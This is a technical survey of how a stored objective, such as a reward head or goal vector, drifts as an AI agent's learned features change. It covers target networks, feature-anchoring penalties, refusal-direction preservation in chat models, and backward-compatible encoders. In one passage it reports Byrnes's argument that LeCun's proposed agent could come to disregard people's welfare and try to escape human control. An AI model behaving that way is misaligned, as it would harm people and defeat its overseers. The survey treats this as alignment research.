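In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent whose designers fix its basic drives in advance through an *intrinsic cost*, a function that measures how undesirable the present state is. A trainable *critic* predicts the intrinsic cost of later states. Both take state features from the agent's perception or world model as input. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that learning couldn't push the agent toward bad behaviour.

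However, the intrinsic cost takes as input features from networks that keep learning, so it has the same problem as an old reward head on a new encoder. The critic doesn't solve this, since it trains on the intrinsic cost and would learn its errors. Designers could avoid the problem for quantities with their own sensors, such as battery charge or the force on a joint. They could also freeze the part of perception that produces these features.

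Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader objection that would apply even if the learned features stayed fixed. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2023), he argued that LeCun's paper doesn't specify an intrinsic cost that would make an agent kind or controllable. In his view, the drives it sketches would more likely produce an agent that doesn't care about people's welfare and tries to escape their control.

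Byrnes had earlier described a way to connect fixed drives to learned features in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays about the brain. Genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent a particular food, because each brain learns this for itself. Byrnes proposes that innate circuits train predictors to predict those circuits' upcoming signals from the learned activity. One predictor might use the thought of a meal to predict that salivation will be needed. When the food arrives, taste provides the correct value and the predictor adjusts.

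Such a predictor has the same function as DreamerV3's reward head, with taste in place of the saved reward. It can adjust as the learned activity changes because the innate circuit receives taste signals directly. The proposal is a hypothesis about brains, and the predictor, like any jointly trained head, needs an independent signal to correct it. In Byrnes's account, the innate circuits sometimes have no information of their own and use the predictor's output instead, so nothing independent corrects the predictor during those periods. Taste can establish whether the food was good, but no comparable sensor detects whether a person has been misled or harmed, so people would have to keep supplying the labels for such an objective.

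## Slow copies and target networks

A saved reward can correct a reward head because the reward doesn't depend on the network. An agent that estimates long-run reward has no such fixed labels, because each training target includes one of the network's own estimates. Target networks steady learning by making those estimates change more slowly, but they don't stop a stored objective from losing its original meaning.

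### Why the targets move

In *Q-learning*, a network with weights θ learns Q(s, a; θ), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward. When the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, training moves Q(s, a; θ) toward the target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ)

Only the reward r comes from outside the network. Consecutive camera images look alike, so an update that raises the estimated value of one image usually raises the estimate for the next one too. This raises the target, which leads to a further increase, and the estimates can grow without limit.

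DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games, made a simple countermeasure standard. It computes the second part of the target with a delayed copy of the network, whose weights are θ̄. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to update this copy:

- Periodic copying sets θ̄ ← θ every K steps and leaves θ̄ alone in between.
- A moving average sets θ̄ ← (1−τ)θ̄ + τθ after every step, where τ is a small number.

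### How far the copy lags

With τ = 0.005, each update keeps 99.5% of the copy's previous weights. After n updates, the original weights make up 0.995ⁿ of the copy. This share falls to half after about 138 updates and to 0.7% after 1,000.

Suppose the network's weights move by the same vector v at every step, and let e be the gap θ − θ̄ just after the copy has updated. The network's next step adds v to the gap, and the copy's next update removes a fraction τ of the total:

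e ← (1−τ)(e + v)

The gap stops growing at e = (1−τ)v/τ, which is 199v for τ = 0.005.

| Steps | Network has moved | Copy has moved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100v | 22v | 78v |
| 1,000 | 1,000v | 802v | 198v |
| 10,000 | 10,000v | 9,801v | 199v |
| 100,000 | 100,000v | 99,801v | 199v |

Copying every 399 steps gives the same average gap, although the gap then swings between 0 and 398v.

A slow copy therefore limits the gap between the copy and the network, but not how far both move. This also holds when the drift is random, as in the linear networks whose features diffuse during training. If each step moves a weight by an independent random amount of typical size σ, the gap settles at about 10σ. After a million steps, the weight and its copy have typically moved about 1,000σ from where they started.

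The copy smooths out brief movements in the weights. If a weight fluctuates randomly around a fixed value, the copy's fluctuations are about a twentieth as large. This makes the copy a steadier source of training targets than the network itself.

Suppose the quarter turn that reversed the rewards for upright and fallen cups is spread evenly over 10,000 steps. A slow copy of that linear encoder trails the current one by about 1.8°, which delays the stored objective's failure by about 200 steps. By the end, the copy's features have turned by about 88°. The old head originally gave the upright cup 2 and the fallen cup 0. It now gives them 0.06 and 1.00 with the copy's features, and 0 and 1 with the current encoder's.

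### Three uses for a copy

A *slow value target* supplies estimates of future reward. Its weights can change safely because real rewards keep entering the targets and correcting the estimates. If the reward r instead comes from an old reward head on drifting features, the targets lose this correction, and the target network steadily trains the agent on values for the wrong reward.

A *slow encoder* can play a similar role in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels. The main encoder and a small predictor take part of an image and are trained to predict the features that the slow encoder computes for another part or for the whole image. Training uses no reward, so nothing ties a particular feature to upright cups. The slow encoder alone doesn't prevent collapse either. A goal embedding computed with the slow encoder goes out of date as that encoder follows the main one.

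A *copy that never updates* corresponds to τ = 0. It would make a poor value target, because the network would only learn to add one real reward to the copy's fixed estimates. A stored objective, however, does need such a copy.

### When a target network is enough

Most of the theory covers linear Q-learning, in which the network multiplies a fixed set of features by adjustable weights. Even this simple form can diverge. In a well-known example by Baird with seven states and two actions, the weights grow without limit even though the 14 features can represent every set of values exactly.

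Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, show that a target network stops the divergence in Baird's example. While the target network stays fixed, training the main network is an ordinary regression problem. Once this problem is solved, the algorithm copies the main network's weights to the target network and the next round begins. If the features can represent the targets exactly, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which is less than 1, so the estimates converge.

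If the features can't represent the targets, the best available fit may be further from the correct values than the previous estimate was. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with two states and two actions. Action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2. The rewards for the four combinations of state and action are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the network has a single weight θ, with which it estimates their values as θ, 2θ, 2θ and 4θ. If θ starts out positive and the agent tries both actions equally often, each round changes it to

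θ ← 1 + 1.2γθ

For γ above 5/6, the multiplier 1.2γ exceeds 1 and θ grows forever, with or without a target network. At γ = 0.9, the correct values all lie between 35 and 40, but the network can only produce values in the ratio 1:2:2:4.

Chen and colleagues restore stability by *truncation*, which caps the copy's estimates at the largest total reward the agent could earn. In this example the cap is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and θ settles at about 12.3. The estimates then range from 12 to 49, so they are still inaccurate, but they correctly favour action 2 in both states. In general, truncation bounds the error, and the size of the bound depends on how well the features can represent the targets.

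*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives a condition under which a target network is enough for convergence without truncation. In the limit of very long copying intervals, each round multiplies the error by a matrix that depends on which actions currently look best. If every long product of these matrices shrinks the error, whatever their order, and the training steps are small enough, the method converges to the exact solution of the projected problem (the best self-consistent fit that the features allow). This holds for all sufficiently long copying intervals and for all sufficiently small positive values of τ. Intermediate intervals need a separate check. The two-state example fails the condition when γ exceeds 5/6.

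Lee and He (2019) proved in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* that learning with a moving-average target converges when an agent evaluates a fixed policy using fixed linear features. Ordinary learning without a target network also converges in that setting, so the proof does not show that a target network is needed there. In their simulations, learning with a target was slower at first but ended with smaller and less variable errors.

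All of these proofs assume that the features are fixed. They address whether the weights on those features converge, so they don't guarantee convergence while the encoder is still learning.

### How often to update the copy

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, study periodic copying in the simplest case, where the agent keeps a table with one value for every state and action. If Eₙ is the largest error in the table after n copies, the expected error after the next one satisfies

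Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

where ηₙ measures how inaccurately the agent solved the regression in that round. Early in training Eₙ is large, so a rough solution still brings the values closer to the truth. Later, the same inaccuracy would dominate, and the agent needs longer rounds.

Weissmann and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the interval between copies by γ^(−2/3) after each copy, which doubles the interval about every 103 copies when γ = 0.99. Lengthening the interval this way removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on the number of samples needed, compared with the best constant interval. In their experiments with a grid world and a simulated lunar lander, agents trained with short constant intervals sometimes failed completely, those with medium ones learned quickly but stalled, and those with long ones learned slowly but succeeded.

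Pleiss and colleagues keep the usual update rule but change which experiences the agent trains on. They noticed that between two copies, the current network is already close to the next target network. In four small games, it was closer than the existing target network was in 97.8% of snapshots. They therefore favour experiences on which the current network supports the slow copy's target.

Let δ̄ be the change in a value that the slow copy's target calls for, and δ the change that the current network's own target would call for. An experience scores 1 if both changes have the same sign and δ is at least as large as δ̄. Otherwise its score is

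|δ| / (|δ| + |δ − δ̄|)

For example, suppose the current estimate is 5 and the slow copy's target is 8, so δ̄ = 3. If the current network's target is 9, the score is 1. If the current network's target is 4, the score is 0.2, and the agent would probably need to reverse the update after the next copy. The agent draws twice as many experiences as it needs and trains on the half with the higher scores, still using the slow copy's targets.

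Across ten Atari games, this raised the peak score by a median of 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 99%, and added about 3% to the running time. Doubling the amount of training data per step without selecting it brought no similar gain. The method also made scores less sensitive to the copying interval. When Pleiss and colleagues made the interval ten times longer in the four small games, the average score over training fell from 0.292 to 0.226 for ordinary DQN, but only from 0.420 to 0.411 with selection.

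The score is no use for detecting drift away from an old objective, because it compares the network with a recent copy of itself. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two can agree because both are wrong in the same way. Under steady drift, the gap between them stays the same no matter how far both have moved.

### Keeping only an old last layer

A full target network doubles the memory needed for value networks. In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) instead keep an old copy of only the last linear layer and apply it to the current network's features. Every T steps, a newer version of the layer replaces the old one.

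Across 15 Atari games, removing the target network from a standard DQN agent reduced average performance over the whole of training by 60%. Keeping an old copy of only the last layer limited the reduction to 18%. In networks with layer normalization, which rescales the features within each layer, removing the target network reduced performance by only 10%.

Because the last layer is small, an agent can also have several of them without adding many weights. Vincent and colleagues trained a chain of last layers, each learning from the estimates of the one before, so the agent works on several rounds of Q-learning at once. With ten layers and normalization, the agent performed 6% better than one with a full target network while using about half as many weights. With 50 layers, performance declined slightly, perhaps because the features were not rich enough to support so many.

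This arrangement puts an old linear head on features that keep changing, which is also what makes a stored reward head fail. Vincent and colleagues measured how much each training step changed the targets. The targets changed less than they do without a target network, but more than with a full target network, where the change is zero. The old layer probably works because it is replaced before its errors build up and because each target still contains a real reward. A reward head that has to last for months has neither advantage.

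Ordinary DQN has a milder version of the same mismatch between heads and features. It has a separate output head for each action. Each training example directly updates only the head for the action the agent took, but it also changes the features that all the heads share. Vincent and colleagues think this mismatch helps explain an earlier finding that a single training step can change the agent's preferred action in a substantial share of states.

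### Fast and slow successor features

A target network does not directly pull the weights of the network it copies toward its own. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) adds such a pull to an agent that learns successor features, which are expected discounted sums of future features. Chua and colleagues adapted the idea from a model of how connections between neurons become stable.

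The agent keeps a chain of networks with the same structure. The first learns from experience and chooses the actions. After each training step, its weights move slightly toward those of the second network. Each middle network moves toward both of its neighbours, and each responds about a quarter as fast as the one before it. Recent learning gradually passes down the chain, and the slower networks pull the first one back toward what it learned earlier. An ordinary target network still supplies the training targets.

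Chua and colleagues tested the agent in worlds that change gradually. In one, the agent walked through four slippery rooms, where the chance that a random action replaced its chosen one varied between 0 and 45%. In another, it controlled simulated bodies whose mass changed every ten episodes. The chain of successor features generally learned better than a similar chain of ordinary value networks, and better than agents that reset some of their weights to stay adaptable. Chains with six or nine slow networks did better than those with three. On the humanoid, the most complex body, the competing networks still did worse after being enlarged.

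The advantage of successor features depended on how much the environment changed. When the humanoid's mass varied only mildly, the chain of ordinary value networks did better. When the mass changed without a repeating pattern, the gains from successor features shrank for both the humanoid and a four-legged body. Each network in the chain also adds computation. The updates between networks must use plain gradient steps, because the Adam optimizer rescales the updates and removes the differences in speed.

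These results concern how well an agent keeps learning and don't test whether an old objective keeps its meaning. The features and the reward weights both keep training on real rewards, so the agent never has to rely on a head from an earlier version. Even the slowest network is not a permanent record, because its weights follow those of its faster neighbour and decay slightly toward zero at every step.

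## Regularizers that hold features in place

A target network follows the encoder and does nothing to keep it where it was. A *regularizer* does, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × penalty

These regularizers add a penalty to the loss that grows as the network moves away from a reference, usually an earlier copy of itself. A change therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the new task's loss by more than λ times the increase in the penalty. The main penalties differ in what they keep close to the reference.

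| What the penalty holds | Penalty | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | ½ Σₖ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)² | Weights with low importance Fₖ |
| Outputs | T² KL(p_old ‖ p_new) | Features, if the output layer changes to match |
| Features on anchor images | Mean of ‖φ(x) − φ_old(x)‖² | Features of images unlike the anchors |
| The score of one stored head | Mean of (w·(φ(x) − φ_old(x)))² | Features, in any direction at right angles to w |

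### Penalties on the weights

The simplest version sets every Fₖ to 1 and pulls all weights equally toward their old values θₖ*. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) uses this penalty to fine-tune a language model together with a reward head, so that the model learns better features for the head without losing its ability to write. Ordinary weight decay would be a poor substitute because it pulls weights toward zero and can make forgetting worse.

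After a network has learned a task, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), estimates an importance Fₖ for each weight. Fₖ is large if a small change in that weight would change the network's outputs a lot. During later training, EWC penalizes changes to important weights heavily and changes to unimportant ones hardly at all.

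EWC can restrain feature drift even when that drift leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose a network computes v·a·x, where the encoder weight a and the output weight v both start at 1, and a separate reward head takes the feature a·x as input. Doubling a and halving v leaves the output unchanged but doubles the reward. EWC penalizes both changes because it assigns an importance to each weight separately and doesn't account for the way the changes cancel in the output.

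It gives no such protection to features that the old task didn't use. If the network learned to tell red cups from blue ones, the weights that encode tilt may have almost no importance, even though a stored reward head depends on them. A team can protect these weights by computing the importances from the stored head, using the average of (∂r/∂θₖ)² over the anchor images.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested EWC on sequences of digit-recognition tasks with scrambled or rotated images, in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Networks trained with EWC forgot much less than networks trained without protection, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. The researchers didn't test a stored head.

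### Penalties on the outputs

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) needs no data from the old task. Before training, it passes the new task's images through the old network and records its outputs for the old task. It then trains the network on the new task while penalising changes from the recorded outputs. The table shows the usual form of this penalty, where KL measures how far the new output probabilities are from the recorded ones, and the temperature T makes both sets of probabilities less extreme. Raising λ favours the old task over the new one.

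The features can still rotate under this penalty because the output layer can rotate with them, and a separately stored head may then give wrong scores. To prevent this, a team has to include the head's scores among the outputs the penalty covers and keep the head's weights frozen.

The penalty also holds features in place only on the images used for training, so a team should add its old anchor images to the training set, because they cover states that the new images may lack.

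### Penalties on the features

Feature anchoring stores the old encoder's features for a set of anchor images and penalizes the new encoder for moving away from them. It protects every head, goal vector and cut-off at once, at least on images similar to the anchors. Retrieval engineers use related penalties to match the features of separately trained models, but in feature anchoring the new encoder starts from the old one's weights and only has to keep its features close to the old ones.

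The penalty often constrains the features more than an objective needs. With 1,000 features, it constrains 1,000 numbers for each anchor image, but a linear head combines them into one.

### Penalizing only what the objective reads

Let Δ(x) = φ(x) − φ_old(x) be the movement of one image's features. It has a part along the head's weights w and a part Δ⊥ at right angles to them, so its squared length is

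‖Δ‖² = (w·Δ)² / ‖w‖² + ‖Δ⊥‖²

Only the first part changes the head's score, but feature anchoring penalizes both. Dropping the second and the constant factor 1/‖w‖² leaves

(w·(φ(x) − φ_old(x)))²

This penalty is zero exactly when the image keeps its old score, so it penalizes any change in the reward but doesn't restrict feature movements that leave the reward unchanged. It is therefore the least restrictive way to keep one known linear reward fixed on the anchors.

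This penalty protects only the score computed with w. If w = (1, 0) and an upright cup's features move from (2, 0) to (2, 5), the penalty is zero and the cup still scores 2. A second head with weights (0, 1) now scores the cup 5 instead of 0, and the cup is 5 units from a goal vector stored at (2, 0). The team can add one penalty per objective, but as the heads come to cover every direction in the feature space, the penalties together become as restrictive as anchoring all the features.

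For an objective that isn't linear, the team can penalize the change in the reward itself. With a goal photograph x_g that the team encodes again after each update, the penalty is

(‖φ(x) − φ(x_g)‖ − ‖φ_old(x) − φ_old(x_g)‖)²

The feature space can then rotate freely, but it can't stretch in a way that changes how far the anchors are from the goal.

A score penalty also needs little storage, since the team can save one old score for each anchor image and objective instead of running the old encoder during training. But the encoder, like a refitted head, may learn to reproduce those scores from a different cue, so the anchors need to include images where the old and new cues disagree.

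#### A test on refusals

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same penalty to chat models in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. In each layer, they subtracted the average activation on benign requests from the average on malicious ones. The resulting *refusal direction* strongly influences whether a model refuses a request. When they fine-tuned three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, this direction drifted throughout training, most sharply at the start.

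ProCon records how far each training example's activations extend along the original refusal direction and penalizes changes in that distance. The penalty is the absolute change, not its square, summed over all layers and all the words the model learns to produce. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2, the direction usually drifted less and the models became safer without losing performance on the new tasks. Weights of 1 or 2 made the models safer still but worse at the tasks. Restricting even a single direction can therefore reduce task performance, at least when the penalty applies in every layer.

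Du and colleagues improved the trade-off in two ways. They used a strong penalty early in training, when the drift was fastest, and then returned to ordinary fine-tuning. They also added about 1,000 safety-related examples, because the original training data had little that would show whether the refusal direction still worked. Dropping the penalty after the early phase suits a model that only has to keep refusing, but with a stored reward head it would allow the scores to drift for the rest of training.

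*RefusalGuard* (2026) protects several directions in each layer instead of one. If the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal-related part of the activations, then P = BBᵀ extracts that part, and any activation h splits into Ph and (I − P)h. The method softly constrains Ph and leaves (I − P)h free for the new task. A team with several reward heads could build B from the heads' weight vectors.

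### Subgoals in a moving feature space

Some agents depend on stable features while they are still learning them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, studied an agent whose high-level policy chooses a feature vector g as a subgoal every 50 steps. The low-level policy receives the reward −‖φ(s) − g‖, which increases as the encoded state φ(s) gets closer to g. When the encoder changes, the high-level policy's experience of which subgoals work becomes outdated.

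Li and colleagues saw this happen in a maze. Without a stability penalty, the best subgoal from the starting point lay upward in feature space after 250,000 steps and to the right after 650,000, although the maze had not changed.

Their method, HESS, trains the encoder to place consecutive states close together and states 50 steps apart at least a set distance from each other. It adds the penalty

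λ(s)‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖

where φ_old is the encoder just before the current round of updates. Before each round, HESS ranks the saved states by how well their features already meet the training objective. The best 30% get λ(s) = 0.1 and the rest get 0.

HESS holds in place only the features that already fit well, which is meant to keep the representation stable without slowing learning. Those features need little further change. The features of newly discovered states usually fit badly, and holding them in place would preserve the errors. Protecting the well-fitted states lets HESS train more often on the badly fitted ones without disturbing the rest.

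HESS did better than all its competitors on simulated tasks such as guiding a four-legged robot through a maze. It also includes a new exploration strategy, however, so the effect of the penalty has to come from the *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part at a time:

- Removing the penalty did more harm when the agent saw small images than when it received exact positions and speeds, because features are harder to learn from images.
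- Protecting too large a share of the states slowed the learning of the features somewhat and hurt the policies.
- A gradual weighting, which gave every state some protection, did slightly worse than the all-or-nothing choice.
- Updating the encoder every 50 episodes instead of every 100 did slightly worse. With updates every 500 episodes, the agent hardly ever learned the image-based maze.

The last result is a reason not to rely on rare updates for stability, because the features were steady between updates but improved too slowly to be useful.

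HESS protects the states whose features fit well, regardless of how much those states matter to a stored objective. If the robot rarely sees a fallen cup, the features for that state might fit badly and get no protection. The feature space in the HESS experiments also had only two dimensions, so the settings may not transfer to an encoder with a thousand.

#### A probabilistic successor

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, stabilized the subgoal space without a penalty against an old encoder. Their method, HLPS, treats the encoder's output as a noisy measurement of the true subgoal features. It estimates those features with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that here assumes similar states have similar features. If F holds the encoder's outputs for a group of states, C their assumed similarities and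 σ² the noise, the estimate is

Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F

Each state's features therefore depend partly on those of its neighbours, and an error in one output has less effect.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on harder versions of the tasks, with random starting points and goals and with noise added to the robot's position. In Ant Fall, a four-legged robot has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. On this task, HLPS's feature space hardly changed after 5 million training steps, while HESS's kept changing dramatically. This finding is based on plots of the features rather than a measurement of drift.

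| Task, with rewards only for success | HLPS | HESS | LESSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 93% | 84% | 77% |
| Ant Push | 91% | 77% | 71% |
| Ant Fall | 79% | 29% | 54% |
| Ant FourRooms | 89% | 82% | 77% |

The figures are average success rates over ten runs. HESS adds the stability penalty and a new exploration strategy to an earlier method, LESSON. HESS did worse than LESSON in Ant Fall, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its exploration strategy, which counts how often the agent has visited each part of the feature space. When the features keep changing, places the agent knows well can look new.

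Steadier features may not be the cause of the higher success rates, since HLPS also uses a different training loss. Performance fell slightly when that loss was replaced with one like LESSON's, and much more when the probabilistic features were also removed. HLPS doesn't refer to an earlier encoder, so it doesn't protect stored goal vectors.

### Stability across views

A penalty can also compare two versions of one image instead of two versions of the encoder. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, wanted agents trained on clean images to cope with new backgrounds, lighting and other visual changes. VIGOR modifies the TD-MPC2 agent. It passes each image through the encoder twice, once with a slight shift and once with another picture blended over it as well. If z and z̃ are the two feature vectors, the *encoder stabilization* loss is

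‖z̃/‖z̃‖ − z/‖z‖‖²

Training changes z̃ to match z but treats z as a fixed target. A second loss trains the world model to make the same predictions from altered images as from nearly clean ones. This second loss can distort the encoder, so Park and colleagues added encoder stabilization.

| Version | Locomotion and control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 100% | 100% |
| Without encoder stabilization | 93% | 88% |
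| Without consistent predictions | 89% | 46% |
| Without either | 76% | 33% |

The percentages compare average scores under unfamiliar visual conditions with full VIGOR's, on two tasks of each kind. Stabilizing the encoder helps, but consistent predictions matter much more on the robot-arm tasks.

VIGOR's loss doesn't hold features in place over time, although Park and colleagues say it prevents "encoder drift". The target z comes from the current encoder, so if training rotates the features of both versions by the same 90 degrees, the loss stays the same but a stored head fails. VIGOR does reduce the effect of distribution shift. A head that works under its current encoder is more likely to work in a darker kitchen, though new camera angles remained difficult.

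### What stability costs

Si and Qin measured the trade-off between keeping features stable and learning new tasks in an image classifier. They split 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 20 tasks of five classes and trained ten networks on the tasks in order. EWC, with a very large penalty weight of 500,000, almost froze the features, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. With Learning without Forgetting, the features drifted moderately, and the networks remembered old tasks better than with unprotected training while still learning new ones. Replay preserved performance on old tasks best, but the features drifted steadily.

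These methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of drift, so Si and Qin then added feature anchoring to replay. They saved the features of a fixed set of images after the first task and penalized movement away from those features in the last two of the network's four stages. Stronger penalties left less feature drift by the end, but they also lowered the networks' accuracy on new tasks while learning them. Accuracy on the first task stayed high at every penalty strength. Si and Qin plot these results without giving the accuracies as numbers, so the size of the trade-off is less clear than its direction.

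The penalty only hurt the classifier, because replay already preserved performance on the first task, but a stored reward head would have benefited from the penalty.

Much of the movement that the penalty prevented may also have been harmless to some objectives. With replay alone, the CKA between consecutive checkpoints was 0.87–0.97 in the last three stages, and still about 0.68–0.80 after 19 further tasks. The features of individual images changed much more, so the images had roughly kept their positions relative to one another while the feature space rotated. A penalty on changes in the distances between images would permit such rotations and might have smaller drawbacks, and Si and Qin acknowledge that a form of anchoring with smaller drawbacks may exist. They also used only one order of tasks.

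How much these regularizers hinder new learning may depend on the network's spare capacity. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added ten extra linear heads to game-playing agents and penalized the difference between each head's output and 100 times its output at the start of training. The aim was to keep the agents able to learn, not to preserve an objective. Average performance across 57 Atari games improved, but learning slowed in some, including *Asteroids*. Doubling the width of the layer under the heads reduced or removed this disadvantage, and in some games reversed it. A wider encoder might similarly make it easier to learn a new task while preserving an objective.

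### Which earlier encoder to compare with

HESS compares the encoder with its state before the latest round of updates, and Learning without Forgetting makes a new copy before each task. Si and Qin's anchoring always compares against the features saved after the first task. The difference matters once there is more than one update.

Suppose an image has a feature value φ, the new task would like it to be t, and each update finds the minimum of

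(a/2)(φ − t)² + (λ/2)(φ − φ_ref)²

The minimum is at φ = (at + λφ_ref)/(a + λ). If λ is 99 times as large as a, the feature moves 1% of the way from its reference to t. With a fixed reference, it stays there. If the reference is the previous checkpoint, each update moves the feature another 1% of the remaining distance to t.

| Updates | Distance moved, previous checkpoint as reference | Distance moved, fixed reference |
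|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Penalizing change from the previous checkpoint slows drift but doesn't limit its total. Each update looks safe, but after 500 of them the feature is almost where it would have been without the penalty. In HESS's original maze, features that fitted well stayed nearly still until the end of training, probably because training was no longer pushing them to change. They kept moving in the noisier tasks that Wang and colleagues used.

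A fixed reference limits total movement but also prevents changes that the new task needs. The feature can move halfway to t only if the team reduces λ to a. For a single known objective, combining a fixed reference with the score penalty restricts learning much less, because features can still move any distance at right angles to w. If the new task needs movement along w, no value of λ can both allow that movement and keep the score stable, so the team needs a separate frozen encoder for the objective.

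A fixed reference can also turn into a moving one by accident. ProCon compares activations with those of the model at the start of fine-tuning, so the reference is fixed within one run. If a team fine-tunes the model every month and records new reference scores each time, it is comparing each model with the previous checkpoint. To limit drift over a year, the team has to keep using the scores from the encoder on which it first approved the objective.

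## Training new encoders to stay compatible with stored embeddings

Feature anchoring works when the new encoder starts from the old one's weights. A larger network, or one with a different architecture, cannot start from those weights, and two encoders trained separately give the same image unrelated features. Engineers who run image search face this problem at every upgrade, and they have developed ways to train a new encoder so that its features can be compared with stored embeddings. Much of this work could apply to stored goals and reward heads.

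### Galleries and backfilling

An image-search system stores an embedding of every image in its collection, the *gallery*. When a user submits a *query* image, the system encodes it and returns the gallery images with the closest embeddings. If engineers replace the encoder, the embeddings of new queries no longer match the stored ones, so they have to re-encode the whole gallery, a process called *backfilling*.

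Backfilling a large gallery, which holds millions or billions of images, can take months, according to *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (Seo, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2023). It is impossible if the raw images are gone, and operators of face-recognition or surveillance systems may have to delete them to protect privacy, keeping only the embeddings. *Privacy-Preserving Model Upgrades with Bidirectional Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation.

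### Two criteria for compatibility

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, defined what it means for a new encoder to work with an old gallery. In the strict sense, φ_new is backward compatible with φ_old if every pair of images xᵢ and xⱼ satisfies

d(φ_new(xᵢ), φ_old(xⱼ)) ≤ d(φ_old(xᵢ), φ_old(xⱼ)) when both images belong to the same class, and

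d(φ_new(xᵢ), φ_old(xⱼ)) ≥ d(φ_old(xᵢ), φ_old(xⱼ)) when they belong to different classes.

Here d is a distance between feature vectors, and a class might be all the photographs of one person. With the new encoder, a query must be at least as close as before to stored images of the same person and at least as far as before from images of other people.

Nobody can check every pair in a large gallery, and a single bad pair breaks the rule. Shen and colleagues therefore use an empirical criterion in practice:

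M(φ_new, φ_old) > M(φ_old, φ_old)

M is the search accuracy on a fixed set of queries and a fixed gallery. The first encoder in the brackets embeds the queries and the second embeds the gallery. The new encoder passes if search over the old gallery embeddings is more accurate with its query embeddings than with the old encoder's.

The two criteria can disagree. An unchanged encoder satisfies the strict criterion, because all the distances stay equal, but fails the empirical one, which requires an improvement. An encoder can also pass the empirical criterion while failing some searches that used to succeed, as long as it fixes more searches than it breaks. Seo and colleagues call these new failures "negative flips".

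### Backward-compatible training

Shen and colleagues proposed *backward-compatible training* (BCT), which uses the classifier that engineers normally discard after training a face encoder. Engineers train the encoder together with this classifier, which has one weight vector for each person in the training set, but the search system needs only the encoder.

BCT keeps the old classifier and freezes its weights, w_old. The engineers then train the new encoder and a new classifier, w_new, on the sum of two losses:

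total loss = L(w_new, φ_new) + λ L(w_old, φ_new)

L is the ordinary classification loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct person. The first term trains the new encoder to work well with its own classifier. The second, the *influence loss*, is low only if the old classifier also recognizes people from the new encoder's features. λ sets the weight of the second term.

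This works because the old encoder and the old classifier were trained together, so each person's weight vector points toward that person's old features. If the old classifier, now frozen, can identify a person from the new features, those features must lie in roughly the same region as the stored ones. The method never compares new features with old ones image by image, and the new encoder can have a different architecture.

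The new training set usually includes people who were not in the old classifier's training data. Shen and colleagues create a weight vector for each of them by passing the person's images through the old encoder and averaging the features. They add these vectors to w_old and keep them frozen too. Alternatively, they use the old encoder and classifier to assign probabilities to the new person's images and train the new encoder to reproduce those probabilities.

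#### Results on faces

The main experiment used 1.7 million photographs of 59,000 celebrities. The researchers trained the old encoder on photographs of half of these people and the new one on photographs of all of them. They tested both on 3,531 other people in two ways. In *verification*, the system checks whether two sets of photographs show the same person, with a cut-off that wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. In *search*, it looks for a person in the gallery, with a cut-off that produces a false match for 1% of the people who aren't in it.

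| Encoder for new images, compared with old embeddings | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 77.86% | 59.34% |
| New encoder, trained independently | 0% | 0% |
| New encoder, matched to old features by squared distance | 3.10% | 0.50% |
| New encoder, adapted from Learning without Forgetting | 77.26% | 59.27% |
| BCT, influence loss on the old images | 80.25% | 67.23% |
| BCT, influence loss on all images with synthesized weights | 80.59% | 70.70% |
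| Full backfilling with the independent new encoder | 86.96% | 76.88% |

The last row is the upper bound, since both sides of each comparison use the best encoder. Shen and colleagues report the *update gain*, the fraction of the improvement from the old accuracy to this bound that a method achieves without backfilling. The best version of BCT had an update gain of 30% in verification and 65% in search.

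The influence loss slightly lowers the new encoder's accuracy. When the researchers re-encoded everything with the best BCT encoder, it reached 85.58% in verification and 74.40% in search, 1.4 and 2.5 points below the independent encoder. Engineers who deploy a BCT encoder and backfill later therefore still fall slightly short of the upper bound.

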